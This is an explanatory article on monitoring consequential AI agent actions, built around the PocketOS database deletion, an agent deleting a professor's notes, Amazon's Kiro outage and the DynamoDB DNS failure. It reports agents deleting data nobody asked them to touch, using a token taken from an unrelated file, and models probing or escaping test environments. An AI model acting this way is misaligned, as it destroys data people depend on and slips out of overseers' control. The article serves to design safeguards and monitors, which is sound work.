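# When a single AI agent action has large consequences, and how to monitor for it

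## What an agent's action is, and where it can be watched

An AI agent is an AI model that can act through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an account with a cloud service. People use agents to write software, answer customers, sort email and buy things. Software engineering is the largest use so far, accounting for nearly half of the tool use in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of traffic on the public interface to the company's Claude models.

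An action, or tool call, is one operation that an agent carries out through a tool. A run is all the actions the agent takes on one task. Most actions matter little, but a single call erased the database and backups of the company PocketOS, and thousands of small steps added up to the intrusion at the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. An action is consequential when its effects are large compared with the step itself, whether or not anyone intended them. Anyone who wants to catch such actions has to decide whether to watch each action where it takes effect or many actions together.

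### From an instruction to a changed system

Suppose an engineer at a small firm types "tidy up the test environment". The request goes first to the scaffolding, a layer of ordinary code between the model and its tools. As *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes, the scaffolding combines the request with the agent's standing instructions and any tool results so far, and it turns the model's output into properly formed tool calls.

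The model only produces text. Its first output might be a request to list every resource with "test" in its name. The scaffolding runs that request and returns a list, which includes a storage volume called test-data-2 that nobody has written to for a month. The model's next output names the deletion tool and the volume. The scaffolding sends the request to the cloud provider along with the firm's credential. The provider's software confirms that the credential permits deletion and deletes the volume. The model receives a confirmation and moves on to the next item.

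The call saves the firm a few dollars a month if test-data-2 held old scratch files, but it destroys customer records if a colleague stored them there last spring. The text of the command is the same in both cases. Engineers call operations of this kind "low-level", a term that describes the size of the step. The size of the effect depends on the action's reach, which is everything the action can affect, given the agent's permissions and whatever depends on the thing it changes. Ezell and his co-authors mention a real case in which an agent with remote access to a user's machine made unintended system changes and left the computer unusable.

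An action's effect also depends on whether anyone can undo it. An action is irreversible when no available operation restores the earlier state, and some actions become irreversible only with time. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical assistant whose user asks it to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. If someone had checked sooner, they could have reversed the purchase.

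### Harmful actions, harmful sequences and fragile systems

Deleting the volume with the customer records is a harmful action in the ordinary sense. Someone who knew what was on that volume and saw the call before it ran would have stopped it.

Some harm comes from a series of actions, none of which looks harmful by itself. A click on a website button may be part of a routine interface test, or one of thousands in a click farm, a scheme that defrauds advertisers with fake traffic. The click is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who knew every local fact about it would still let it through. The actions may also be spread across many operators, possibly with none of them at fault. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that one agent rapidly moving money or data between institutions may be no problem, but vast numbers of agents doing so could bring down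 servers or crash a stock market.

A normally harmless action can also have large consequences when it affects a fragile system. Suppose the agent, still tidying, removes an entry that looks disused from the test network's address list. A badly written program elsewhere depends on that entry, and when the program can't find it, it retries so fast that it takes down the payment service. On almost any other network, the removal would have been good maintenance. A monitor that learned to block such removals would mostly block good maintenance, so it is better to fix the program that retries.

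These cases overlap. It would also be fair to say that the real fault for the lost customer records lay with the colleague who put them on a volume named "test", or with the firm that kept no second copy. Looking for a single cause therefore tends to disappoint. In the cheesecake story, Shavit and his co-authors find four parties who could have prevented the loss. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval before purchases, the user could have kept control of the spending, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. For monitoring, the useful question is the narrower one of whether a well-informed observer would have stopped any one call.

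### Edge and aggregate monitoring

Edge monitoring judges each action on its own, at the place where it takes effect and with the local context. Anthropic adopted a measure of this kind in the summer of 2026. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported on July 30 three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It then deployed a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, to detect in real time when a model aggressively probes its testing environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. When the classifier detects such behaviour, the system blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. This makes the classifier a gate, meaning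 a check that can stop an action before the agent carries it out.

Real-time checks can only catch problems that can be recognised immediately, so Chan and his co-authors think such checks are best suited to violations of clear rules, such as forbidden activities, leaks of sensitive information, and breaches of tool limits or usage caps.

Aggregate monitoring judges many actions together, across a run, a group of agents or many deployments. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic does this for models that operate a computer's screen and mouse. A language model condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) long, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. A further pass combines hundreds of these summaries in a single prompt and produces a report on the overall pattern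 of use, typically for one user. The report assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions, so that a human reviewer can check the inference against the originals. This may reveal a click farm, because the model reads summaries of many interactions together. The monitor also flagged attempts to buy precursors for explosives, a harm that its written specification did not explicitly cover.

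Human raters from the company's own safeguards team judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to determine harm, and 98% complete enough. A click farm would show up instead in the reports on whole patterns of use. Sumers and colleagues say only that reviewers found those reports highly reliable, and they admit that quality is harder to measure at that level.

### Where the data come from, and what the verdict covers

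The contrast between edge and aggregate monitoring mixes two separate questions. The first is whether the monitor collects its data where the action takes effect or from a central store. The second is whether each verdict covers one action or many. All four combinations exist.

| | Verdict on one action | Verdict on many actions |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the place of effect | A cloud provider checks one deletion request | A website caps the number of requests from one account per hour |
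| Data from a central store | A developer's classifier scores each request to its model | A summary of summaries covers one user's activity |

Pooling data in one place does not by itself produce aggregate monitoring. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy drew on data from thousands of customers, but the researchers had to analyse tool calls on the public interface one at a time because they could not reconstruct the longer sequences to which the calls belonged. A website that counts requests per account, by contrast, does a modest form of aggregate monitoring using only its own local records.

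In the smallest case of aggregate monitoring, a monitor reads one run from start to end and judges it as a whole. For example, the tidying agent might read a configuration file, copy a password "for the backup script", and then open a connection to an unfamiliar address. Each step could be innocent, but together they look like theft. A monitor that reads the whole run can detect this, but it will miss a scheme spread over a hundred accounts.

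A gate that reads the run's whole history before it rules on the next call is a borderline case. It has more context than a simple filter, but it still judges one call at a time, so it counts as edge monitoring. The distinction matters because such a gate can find each step acceptable given the one before it, without ever checking whether the run as a whole is acceptable.

### Who can see what

No party sees the whole path from the engineer's sentence to the damaged system.

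- The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, has the widest view. It operates the agent, so in principle every input and output is open to it, though Chan and colleagues note that a deployer may choose not to collect or store the inputs, out of respect for users' privacy.

- The developer, which builds the model, sees the requests that deployers send to it, and these can be hard to interpret. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests on its public interface into one session. It cannot tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders ever takes place, nor whether a human reviews the result further downstream. With Claude Code, its own coding agent, the company is developer and deployer at once and can follow the work from start to finish. Time limits the view as well: Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default,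 and that some approved customers had agreements under which it generally stored nothing.

- The host of the affected system, say the cloud provider or the website, receives only the calls that concern its own service. In exchange it can observe what those calls did there. It has no view of the instruction or of the model's reasoning, and it may not even know that the request came from an agent. Chan and his co-authors therefore propose agent identifiers, labels on a request that mark it as an agent's and could point to the particular agent and its user.

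- Outsiders, among them researchers, journalists and the public, mostly depend on what others publish. The public incident databases draw on news reports and voluntary submissions, and Ezell and his co-authors find that they lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. Closer access takes a contract. After the July incidents Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which opened transcripts and staff to METR's investigators for an initial eight weeks.

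When a user downloads a model and runs it independently, there is no outside deployer to monitor it. If the user rents cloud computers, the company that provides them may still be able to notice a large operation, but no such company is involved if the model runs on the user's own hardware.

In the tidying example, the deployer can see that the engineer asked for a clean-up of the *test* environment, but it may not know what is on the volume. The cloud provider may know that a live service read from the volume that morning, but it hasn't seen the instruction. The mistake is the mismatch between what the engineer asked for and what the volume is used for, so neither party's records are enough to reveal it. Someone has to arrange for a monitor at the edge to get some of the deployer's information about intent, and for a central monitor to get some of the host's information about effects.

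### Incidents, hazards and what monitoring is for

The most widely shared terms for such events come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is the same kind of occurrence where harm could plausibly follow but has not, which includes near misses.

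The definition fits agents fairly well. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so an erased company database can qualify even if nobody is hurt. "Indirectly" covers cases where the system is fragile, and "series of events" covers long sequences of actions. Perset and Aranda add that smaller incidents may accumulate into a serious one, but they are describing incidents that are each already harmful, unlike the individual clicks in a click farm. OECD's *Name it to tame it* also lists reversibility among the dimensions of harm, and a disruption of critical infrastructure makes an incident "serious" only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible.

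Monitoring can help prevent an incident, detect it or learn from it, and a design that is good for one of these purposes may be poor for another. Prevention happens before the action takes effect, through a gate, a narrower permission or a human's approval. Shavit and colleagues warn that users who must approve many decisions quickly can give less thought to each. Their lighter alternative is a ledger of actions that the user reviews afterwards, though they say that actions open only to later review should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

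Detection starts once harm is under way. It is measured by the detection delay, the time between a harmful action and the first alert that someone can act on. If an agent permanently deletes data, an alert even one second later is too late to save that data, though it may let someone stop the agent before it reaches the next volume. An alert on the first afternoon of a week-long fraud prevents most of the damage.

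Learning from an incident can take months and needs records that prevention does not. A filter can block a call without keeping a record, but an investigator wants the instruction, the model's reasoning, the call, and the state of the tool before and after. Aviation and healthcare collect reports of near misses as well as accidents to learn from them, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to work out how AI reporting could do the same. The OECD's scheme, described in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), is meant to help others avoid a repeat, but it gives no specific guidance on what a developer or user should do after an incident.

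Anthropic's classifier can serve all three purposes, provided that someone follows up on the alert. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the measure, argues that a classifier that only blocks attempts is a losing strategy, because every attempt, even an unsuccessful one, is an alignment failure that a human should investigate. In the OECD's terms, a blocked attempt that could plausibly have caused harm is a hazard, and nobody can learn from it if the classifier leaves no record.

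## How one call erased PocketOS's database and backups

In April 2026 a real agent did almost exactly what the tidying agent does in the example above. While working in a test environment, it deleted a storage volume that PocketOS's live business depended on. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud hosting company, stored the data.

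Most of what is known about the incident comes from two interested parties. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while he was still waiting to hear whether Railway could recover anything, and he was angry with both Railway and Cursor. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had published a statement yet.

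### From a credential error to a deleted volume

By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, which usually means a login detail does not match what a service expects, though Crane does not give details. The agent then set out to delete a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do, when it could have stopped and reported the problem.

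The agent needed a credential for that, so it looked for an API token, a string of characters that a program sends with a request to prove it has permission. It found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service.

The agent then ran one command. It used curl, a standard program for sending web requests, to send Railway the token, the instruction volumeDelete and a volume's identifier. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held PocketOS's live database. The deletion also erased the backups PocketOS kept through Railway. Crane says this took nine seconds.

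Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and ran the command, and that a live volume was lost. Only Crane reports the staging job, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file, the token's original purpose and the nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* described PocketOS as using the agent on live infrastructure, not only in a test environment. Crane's and TechSpot's accounts can both be true, because the job was in staging but the token worked everywhere.

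It is less clear how a job in staging came to delete the live database. The agent's request named a volume but no environment. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* shows code in which one volume can have separate instances in different environments, and the deletion routine goes through every matching instance. Perhaps a single identifier covered both the staging copy and the live one, or perhaps the agent picked the wrong identifier. Railway could have guarded against both mistakes by requiring an environment in every deletion request. A request for staging would then have deleted only the staging copy, or failed. This assumes that the agent meant to target staging, and the only direct evidence for that is what it wrote afterwards.

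### What PocketOS lost, and for how long

The deletion happened on April 24. Crane's own post places it on a Friday afternoon, which was the 24th, and mentions a Railway announcement on April 23, "the day before our incident". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives April 24. Lushbinary's *AI Agent Production Guardrails* (2026), a software firm's blog post, gives April 25, which is the date of Crane's post according to NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026).

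On the Saturday morning, people arrived at rental lots to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored its most recent usable backup, which was three months old. The firms could work again, but the reservations and sign-ups made since then were missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers whose accounts were no longer in the database. He expected that problem alone to take weeks to fix.

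Many reports stopped at this point in the story. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with a summary labelled as AI-generated, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Crane wrote in his post that he had waited 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible, but he did not say how long the outage lasted.

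PocketOS got its data back. Tom's Hardware reproduces an April 27 post in which Crane says Railway's chief executive had just told him of the recovery. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data". Neither side reports permanent loss, so the best-supported account is that PocketOS went without three months of records for about three days. Its customers still had a weekend of emergency work, and neither side explains how PocketOS combined the recovered database with what those customers had entered into the old one in the meantime.

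### Would a narrower token have helped?

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers because tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. He says he had no warning of this and would never have stored the token if he had known.

Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access. An account token works across everything the user has, a workspace token works within one team's workspace, and a project token works within one project and can be restricted to one environment. OAuth lets a user grant specific permissions to an outside application. PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's website did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

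Crane was therefore wrong that narrower tokens did not exist, but his complaint has more merit than Railway's answer suggests. As Abdelwahab describes them, the first three kinds limit where a token works but not which operations it allows. A token for managing custom domains probably needs access to the live environment, since that is where customers go. If so, a project token restricted to that environment might still have been able to delete the live volume. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, and Railway controlled whether its customers could easily create one.

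PocketOS could have kept the token out of files that its agent could read. An expiry date would also have helped, since Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes the token as long-lived.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's server for MCP, a standard way of linking AI models to tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and no token is left on disk. The agent gets a fixed set of tools, so in his view it cannot "go rogue". That claim goes too far, because the agent in April got around Railway's safer routes by sending a raw request with a token it had found. It could do the same with the MCP server connected if the old token were still on the machine.

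### Confirmation or delay

Railway already had the protection that PocketOS needed, but only on its website. In August 2025, Railway announced that customers could restore a volume within 48 hours of deleting it (*Image Upgrades, Passkeys, Restore Deleted Volumes*, 2025). The website also allows only administrators to make destructive changes, and they must pass a two-factor check if they have set one up. The agent used Railway's API, which deleted volumes immediately.

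At least one Railway employee knew about this gap before the PocketOS deletion. On April 13, eleven days earlier, another customer had two volumes attached to one database service and tried to fix the conflict by deleting one through the same call. The customer deleted the wrong one and asked in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) whether Railway could recover the live data. A Railway employee replied that deletion through this interface was immediate and permanent, and that it bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. The post doesn't mention an AI agent, and the mistake appears to have been human.

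Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete alone, such as typing the volume's name or responding to a text message or email. Typing the name probably wouldn't work, because an agent that can find a volume's identifier can usually find its name. A text message to a person would have stopped the call, provided the person read it carefully. But it would also stop scripts that delete volumes for good reasons overnight, when nobody is awake to confirm. Abdelwahab points out that such scripts rely on the interface carrying out a valid request without further confirmation.

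Delayed deletion avoids that difficulty because the script gets its answer immediately while the data stays recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab explains that the software marks the volume with a deletion time and emails the administrators. If somebody cancels before then, the software removes the mark and restores the volume. It also removes the mark if the process fails. Otherwise, it destroys the data at the deletion time.

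In his simplified code, the software deletes immediately if the request lacks a user or a record of the change, so an incomplete request gets less protection than a complete one. It also accepts a signal that overrides the delay, so the delay protects against a runaway agent only if the agent's token cannot send that signal.

In the week after the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs, according to its May 1 changelog. That delay would have given PocketOS enough time to cancel the deletion. By his own account, Crane noticed it and publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which would have left him nearly two days.

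The delay causes minor problems. An anonymous customer could not restart a service because the old volume still counted against a storage limit (*Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*). Another customer, meirelon, saw the volumes still on the list, concluded that the deletion had failed, and kept repeating it (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*). An agent could easily make the same mistake and look for a more forceful way to delete the volumes.

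### Backups kept apart

Crane's harshest criticism is that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. According to the Railway documentation he quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Such backups let a developer restore yesterday's version of damaged data, but they don't protect against deletion of the volume, because the same action deletes both the data and the backups.

Abdelwahab gives a milder account, writing that the deletion carried over to the backups and made them "look unavailable" on the website. He says Railway now delays deleting backups too, and keeps separate off-site disaster backups for every customer, even those who haven't set up their own. He does not say which copy Railway's engineers used for PocketOS.

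The off-site copies probably explain why the loss was temporary, but a customer could not have counted on them. The employee who answered antjanlaban on April 13 called the deletion permanent and did not mention disaster backups. Crane could not reverse the deletion on Friday evening, but Railway turned out to have a way to restore the data, so whether an action is reversible depends partly on who can reverse it and how soon.

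Railway controlled where it stored the backups it sold, but PocketOS could have kept a recent copy with another company. A nightly export would have reduced the gap in PocketOS's data from three months to a day at most, even if Railway had recovered nothing. It would also have worked even if no one had foreseen that an agent would search for a token.

### The agent's explanation

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent wrote in its reply, "I violated every principle I was given". It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked the volume's identifier or read Railway's documentation, and should have asked first. Crane published the reply as a confession and presents it as proof that he is not speculating about what went wrong.

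Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, warned that Crane's account is not wholly reliable because it depends heavily on the AI's own diagnosis of what went wrong. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* gave a similar warning. NDTV, however, printed the agent's line about guessing as though Crane had said it about himself.

The warnings are right because a language model generates text that fits the conversation so far. By that point the conversation presumably contained the deletion command, the agent's rules, and a question from a man whose database had just been deleted. A different model, shown the same conversation, could have written much the same confession without having deleted anything. The confession may still be accurate, but it gives little information about what caused the deletion beyond what was already in the record.

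Some of its claims, such as whether the agent opened the documentation or whether anyone had asked for a deletion, are easy to check against a full log of the run, but Crane did not include that log in his post. No list of commands could confirm the claim that the agent "guessed". Any reasoning the model wrote before the call would be better evidence. Better still, someone could rebuild the situation and run it many times, changing one detail at a time, to see which ones make the deletion more likely.

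The confession also makes one of the rules look clearer than it was. The agent quotes an instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, but the agent deleted the volume with a web request to a hosting company. A sensible person would see that the spirit of the rule applied, but the quoted wording does not cover this case, so it is hard to tell whether the agent disregarded a clear prohibition or acted where the written rules had a gap. Crane concluded that instructions to a model are only advice and that the token system and the hosting company's software have to enforce the limits, which holds in either case.

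### William Baude's lecture notes

A deletion in November 2026 had a much smaller effect. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of constitutional law notes and went to lunch. He described the result on November 6, according to *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* recounts that he came back to a message from the agent saying it had deleted his final syllabus for the current term and a year of class notes "by accident". It had found one wrong page reference but had not corrected it.

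Baude recovered everything through the version history of Dropbox, a file storage service (NDTV, *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*).

In both cases the agent deleted valuable data that nobody had asked it to touch, and the owner recovered it. Dropbox had kept earlier versions of Baude's files that survived the deletion, so he could restore them himself. Crane needed engineers at another company, who for more than 30 hours could not tell him whether they would succeed. Other businesses also depended on PocketOS's database that weekend, while the damage to Baude's files had affected only his own work by the time he restored them.

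Tom's Hardware treats the Baude case as less egregious because the agent seems to have deleted the files by accident rather than of its own volition. That distinction rests largely on the two agents' own messages, so it has the same weakness as the confession. When Baude objected, the agent blamed its "own carelessness", which is a fitting apology but does not explain how checking page numbers led to a deletion. Its first message was more useful. Before Baude asked, the agent had named the missing files, said they were still missing, and suggested Dropbox, all of which he could verify.

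### What a monitor could have done in nine seconds

Nobody can read an alert, understand it and intervene in nine seconds. A check by a gate can take longer, because the nine seconds start only when the gate lets the request through.

A gate would have had the most information on the developer's machine, where Cursor's software ran the command. It could have compared the request with the rest of the run, which showed that the job concerned staging, the user had not asked for any deletion, and the token came from an unrelated file. According to Cursor's documentation, which Crane quotes, guardrails can stop commands that would destroy production environments. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had switched them on, or whether it required a person to approve each command. A simple filter might well have missed this command, because developers routinely use curl for harmless purposes and the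 dangerous part was the word volumeDelete inside the text that curl sent.

Railway could have added a second check on its own side that held the request if a running service was using the volume. Crane asks for this kind of warning. The check might have been less helpful to antjanlaban, whose service had both volumes attached but was failing to start.

A monitor that followed the whole run could have acted earlier than either gate. The agent hit a credential problem, searched for another credential, and took one that belonged to a different job. That sequence is suspicious even before any deletion, and a monitor could have paused the run there. It would also have raised many false alarms, because coding agents often have legitimate reasons to read files that contain credentials. An alert sent only after the run would have helped little, because Crane found out within ten minutes anyway.

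Monitoring across many customers is too slow to save a particular database. A daily summary of activity on Railway would have shown PocketOS's deletion as one valid request among many, and the data would have been gone before anyone read it. Such monitoring could have helped earlier, through the complaint of April 13 about the same call. If Railway had treated that complaint as a sign of a flaw in its interface, it would have had eleven days to extend the 48-hour delay to that call before the PocketOS agent made it.

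## How a single change spread in two Amazon cloud outages

The PocketOS deletion also hurt car rental firms that had no dealings with Railway. How far such harm spreads might depend on who acted, or on what they changed and how much else relied on it. Two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing power and storage, allow a rough comparison. Press reports linked a small outage in December 2025 to an AI coding agent. The much larger outage of October 19 and 20, 2025 began with a conflict between two ordinary automated processes and involved no AI agent.

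### The Cost Explorer outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a system used by AWS customers had been down for 13 hours in mid-December. Its sources were four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment here usually means the servers and settings a service runs on. Rebuilding one is a normal way to fix a persistent fault, but the service is unavailable until the new environment works.

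Amazon published a rebuttal saying the disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. A spokesperson told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that the region was one of the two AWS has in mainland China. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and no customer contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon called it "brief" but gave no duration to compare with the 13 hours.

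Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, although they normally would. Amazon's explanation is consistent with that report. The agent inherited the engineer's overly broad permissions, and nobody else had to approve the change.

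The permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why the agent chose it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but its reply does not address whether a competent engineer would have done so.

Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, so either someone had changed that setting or someone approved the deletion. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that the setting had been changed. A mistaken approval would be harder to fix than a changed setting.

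Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A second reviewer can catch mistakes by an engineer or an agent, so the new rule is consistent with the claim of user error, although The Decoder suggests the two are in tension. The rule is stronger evidence that a review step was missing than that the agent was at fault.

### How DynamoDB lost its address

The October outage is much better documented, because AWS published a detailed account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database that AWS's customers and many of AWS's own services use. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. The machines behind DynamoDB's name change constantly as AWS adds capacity or replaces broken hardware, so software keeps the DNS records up to date.

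That software has two parts. A Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a program called the Enactor, each in a separate group of data centres, put the plans into effect. AWS runs three so that updates continue if one fails, but this also means that two of them can work on the same address at once. On the night of October 19, one Enactor was unusually slow and another was working at normal speed:

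1. The slow Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the one in use. It then began updating addresses one by one, but it hit delays and had to retry several of them.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans. The fast Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it to every address.
3. The fast Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
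4. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and that result was now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, although DynamoDB's main address was now using it. This removed every numerical address from the record.

Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that occurs only when separate processes act in a particular order. From 11:48 PM Pacific time (used for the rest of this section), programs that looked up DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region got an empty answer. Customers with copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies.

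The deletion also left the DNS software in an inconsistent state that prevented all three Enactors from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. Much like the tidying agent that deleted test-data-2, the clean-up wrongly treated the plan's age as a sign that nothing was using it.

### The services that depended on DynamoDB

This deletion's effects spread widely through dependencies, where one service needs another to do its own work. By 11:51 PM, customers were getting errors from Lambda, which runs their code on demand, and from the service that issues temporary credentials. Many could not sign in to AWS's website. By 11:56 PM, the problems had reached Amazon Connect, which companies use to run call centres. PPC Land counted 142 affected services, and Bloomberg's *Amazon Cloud Reputation Takes Hit After Outage Lasting 15 Hours* (2025) reported disruption at hundreds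 of companies, including Apple and McDonald's.

AWS divides its cloud into regions partly to contain failures, but some services depended on systems in other regions. Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, relied on an identity service in Northern Virginia to look up user groups. As a result, Redshift customers in every region could not run queries with one common type of login for about an hour and a half.

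AWS's customer support site failed despite a safeguard against this kind of event. The site switched to another region as planned, and it was designed to bypass a system holding account information if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

A less visible dependency did the most to prolong the outage. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, uses a program to keep track of the physical machines underneath. The program holds a lease on each machine, a temporary claim that it must renew every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but EC2 cannot start a new one on a machine without a lease.

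### Why recovery took so long

Engineers restored the DNS record at 2:25 AM, just over two and a half hours into the outage, and customers could connect again by 2:40 AM as their computers discarded the stored empty answers. AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20 PM, nearly twelve hours after the repair.

The first obstacle was retry load, the extra work created when programs repeat failed requests. Once DynamoDB recovered, the management program tried to renew leases across the whole region at once. Suppose it can complete 1,000 leases a minute and gives up on any attempt that takes longer than five minutes. If 100,000 machines need a lease, only the first 5,000 get one in time. The other 95,000 attempts expire and go back in the queue, and the program spends its time on attempts already too old to succeed. Renewals for the first 5,000 machines soon have to wait in the same queue, so those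 leases may expire too.

AWS gives no such figures but describes the same pattern, which it calls "congestive collapse". The program was working at full capacity but making no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied the queues. Every physical machine had a lease again by 5:28 AM.

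Each new virtual server needs network settings before it can communicate, and a separate program sends them out. That program now had to deliver hours of delayed settings that had piled up while EC2 was stuck, and by 6:21 AM it was falling behind. Customers could start new servers, but those servers could not connect to anything until their settings arrived. Delivery times returned to normal at 10:36 AM.

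The late settings then disrupted the load balancers, which spread traffic across many servers. An automatic health check tests these servers and removes any that fail. It began testing new servers before their network settings arrived, so it removed healthy servers, put them back when a later test succeeded, and removed them again. This switching overloaded the health check. The resulting delays triggered an automatic failover, which took more working capacity out of service. At 9:36 AM, engineers turned the failover off and the connection errors stopped.

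By then the load balancer fault had brought back problems in services that had already recovered. From 7:04 AM, people calling companies that used Amazon Connect again heard busy tones or silence. Lambda lost some of its internal servers and could not easily replace them because EC2 still had trouble launching new ones.

Part of the delay was deliberate, because engineers limited new EC2 requests until they were confident that the system could cope. They started to relax the limits at 11:23 AM, and EC2 was working normally at 1:50 PM. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) by ThousandEyes, which sells network monitoring, argues that restoring full traffic faster would probably have caused new failures. Redshift did not fully recover for some customers until 4:05 AM on October 21. It had tried to replace servers whose credentials had expired, but the replacements stalled because EC2 could not supply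 new servers.

A similar failure hit Microsoft in November 2026. Its gateway servers, which handle incoming traffic for email and other services, had already lost about 14% of their capacity when traffic rose sharply. According to Kiến Thức's *Ba sự cố liên tiếp làm rung chuyển hạ tầng số Mỹ*, an automatic mechanism moved users from failing servers to working ones, which overloaded those too. More than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding within two hours. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* reports that Microsoft blamed a hidden software defect that appeared under certain loads.

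AWS planned repairs for both the first fault and its spread. It switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove, limit incoming work based on queue length, and test how EC2's management program recovers. These last three changes would help after a loss of DynamoDB from any cause. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier loss, in September 2015, that also affected other services in the same part of the United States.

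### What monitors saw

A monitor that read only the clean-up's command would have seen a routine deletion of an old plan. A gate could have checked on the spot whether DynamoDB's address was using that plan, found that it was, and blocked the deletion. An even simpler gate could have blocked any change that left a live service with no addresses. Neither gate would have needed information about which services depended on DynamoDB.

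The gate's check and the deletion must form a single step that no other process can interrupt. Otherwise, an Enactor could put the old plan into use between the check and the deletion. The slow Enactor had a similar problem, because the result of its own check was out of date by the time it acted.

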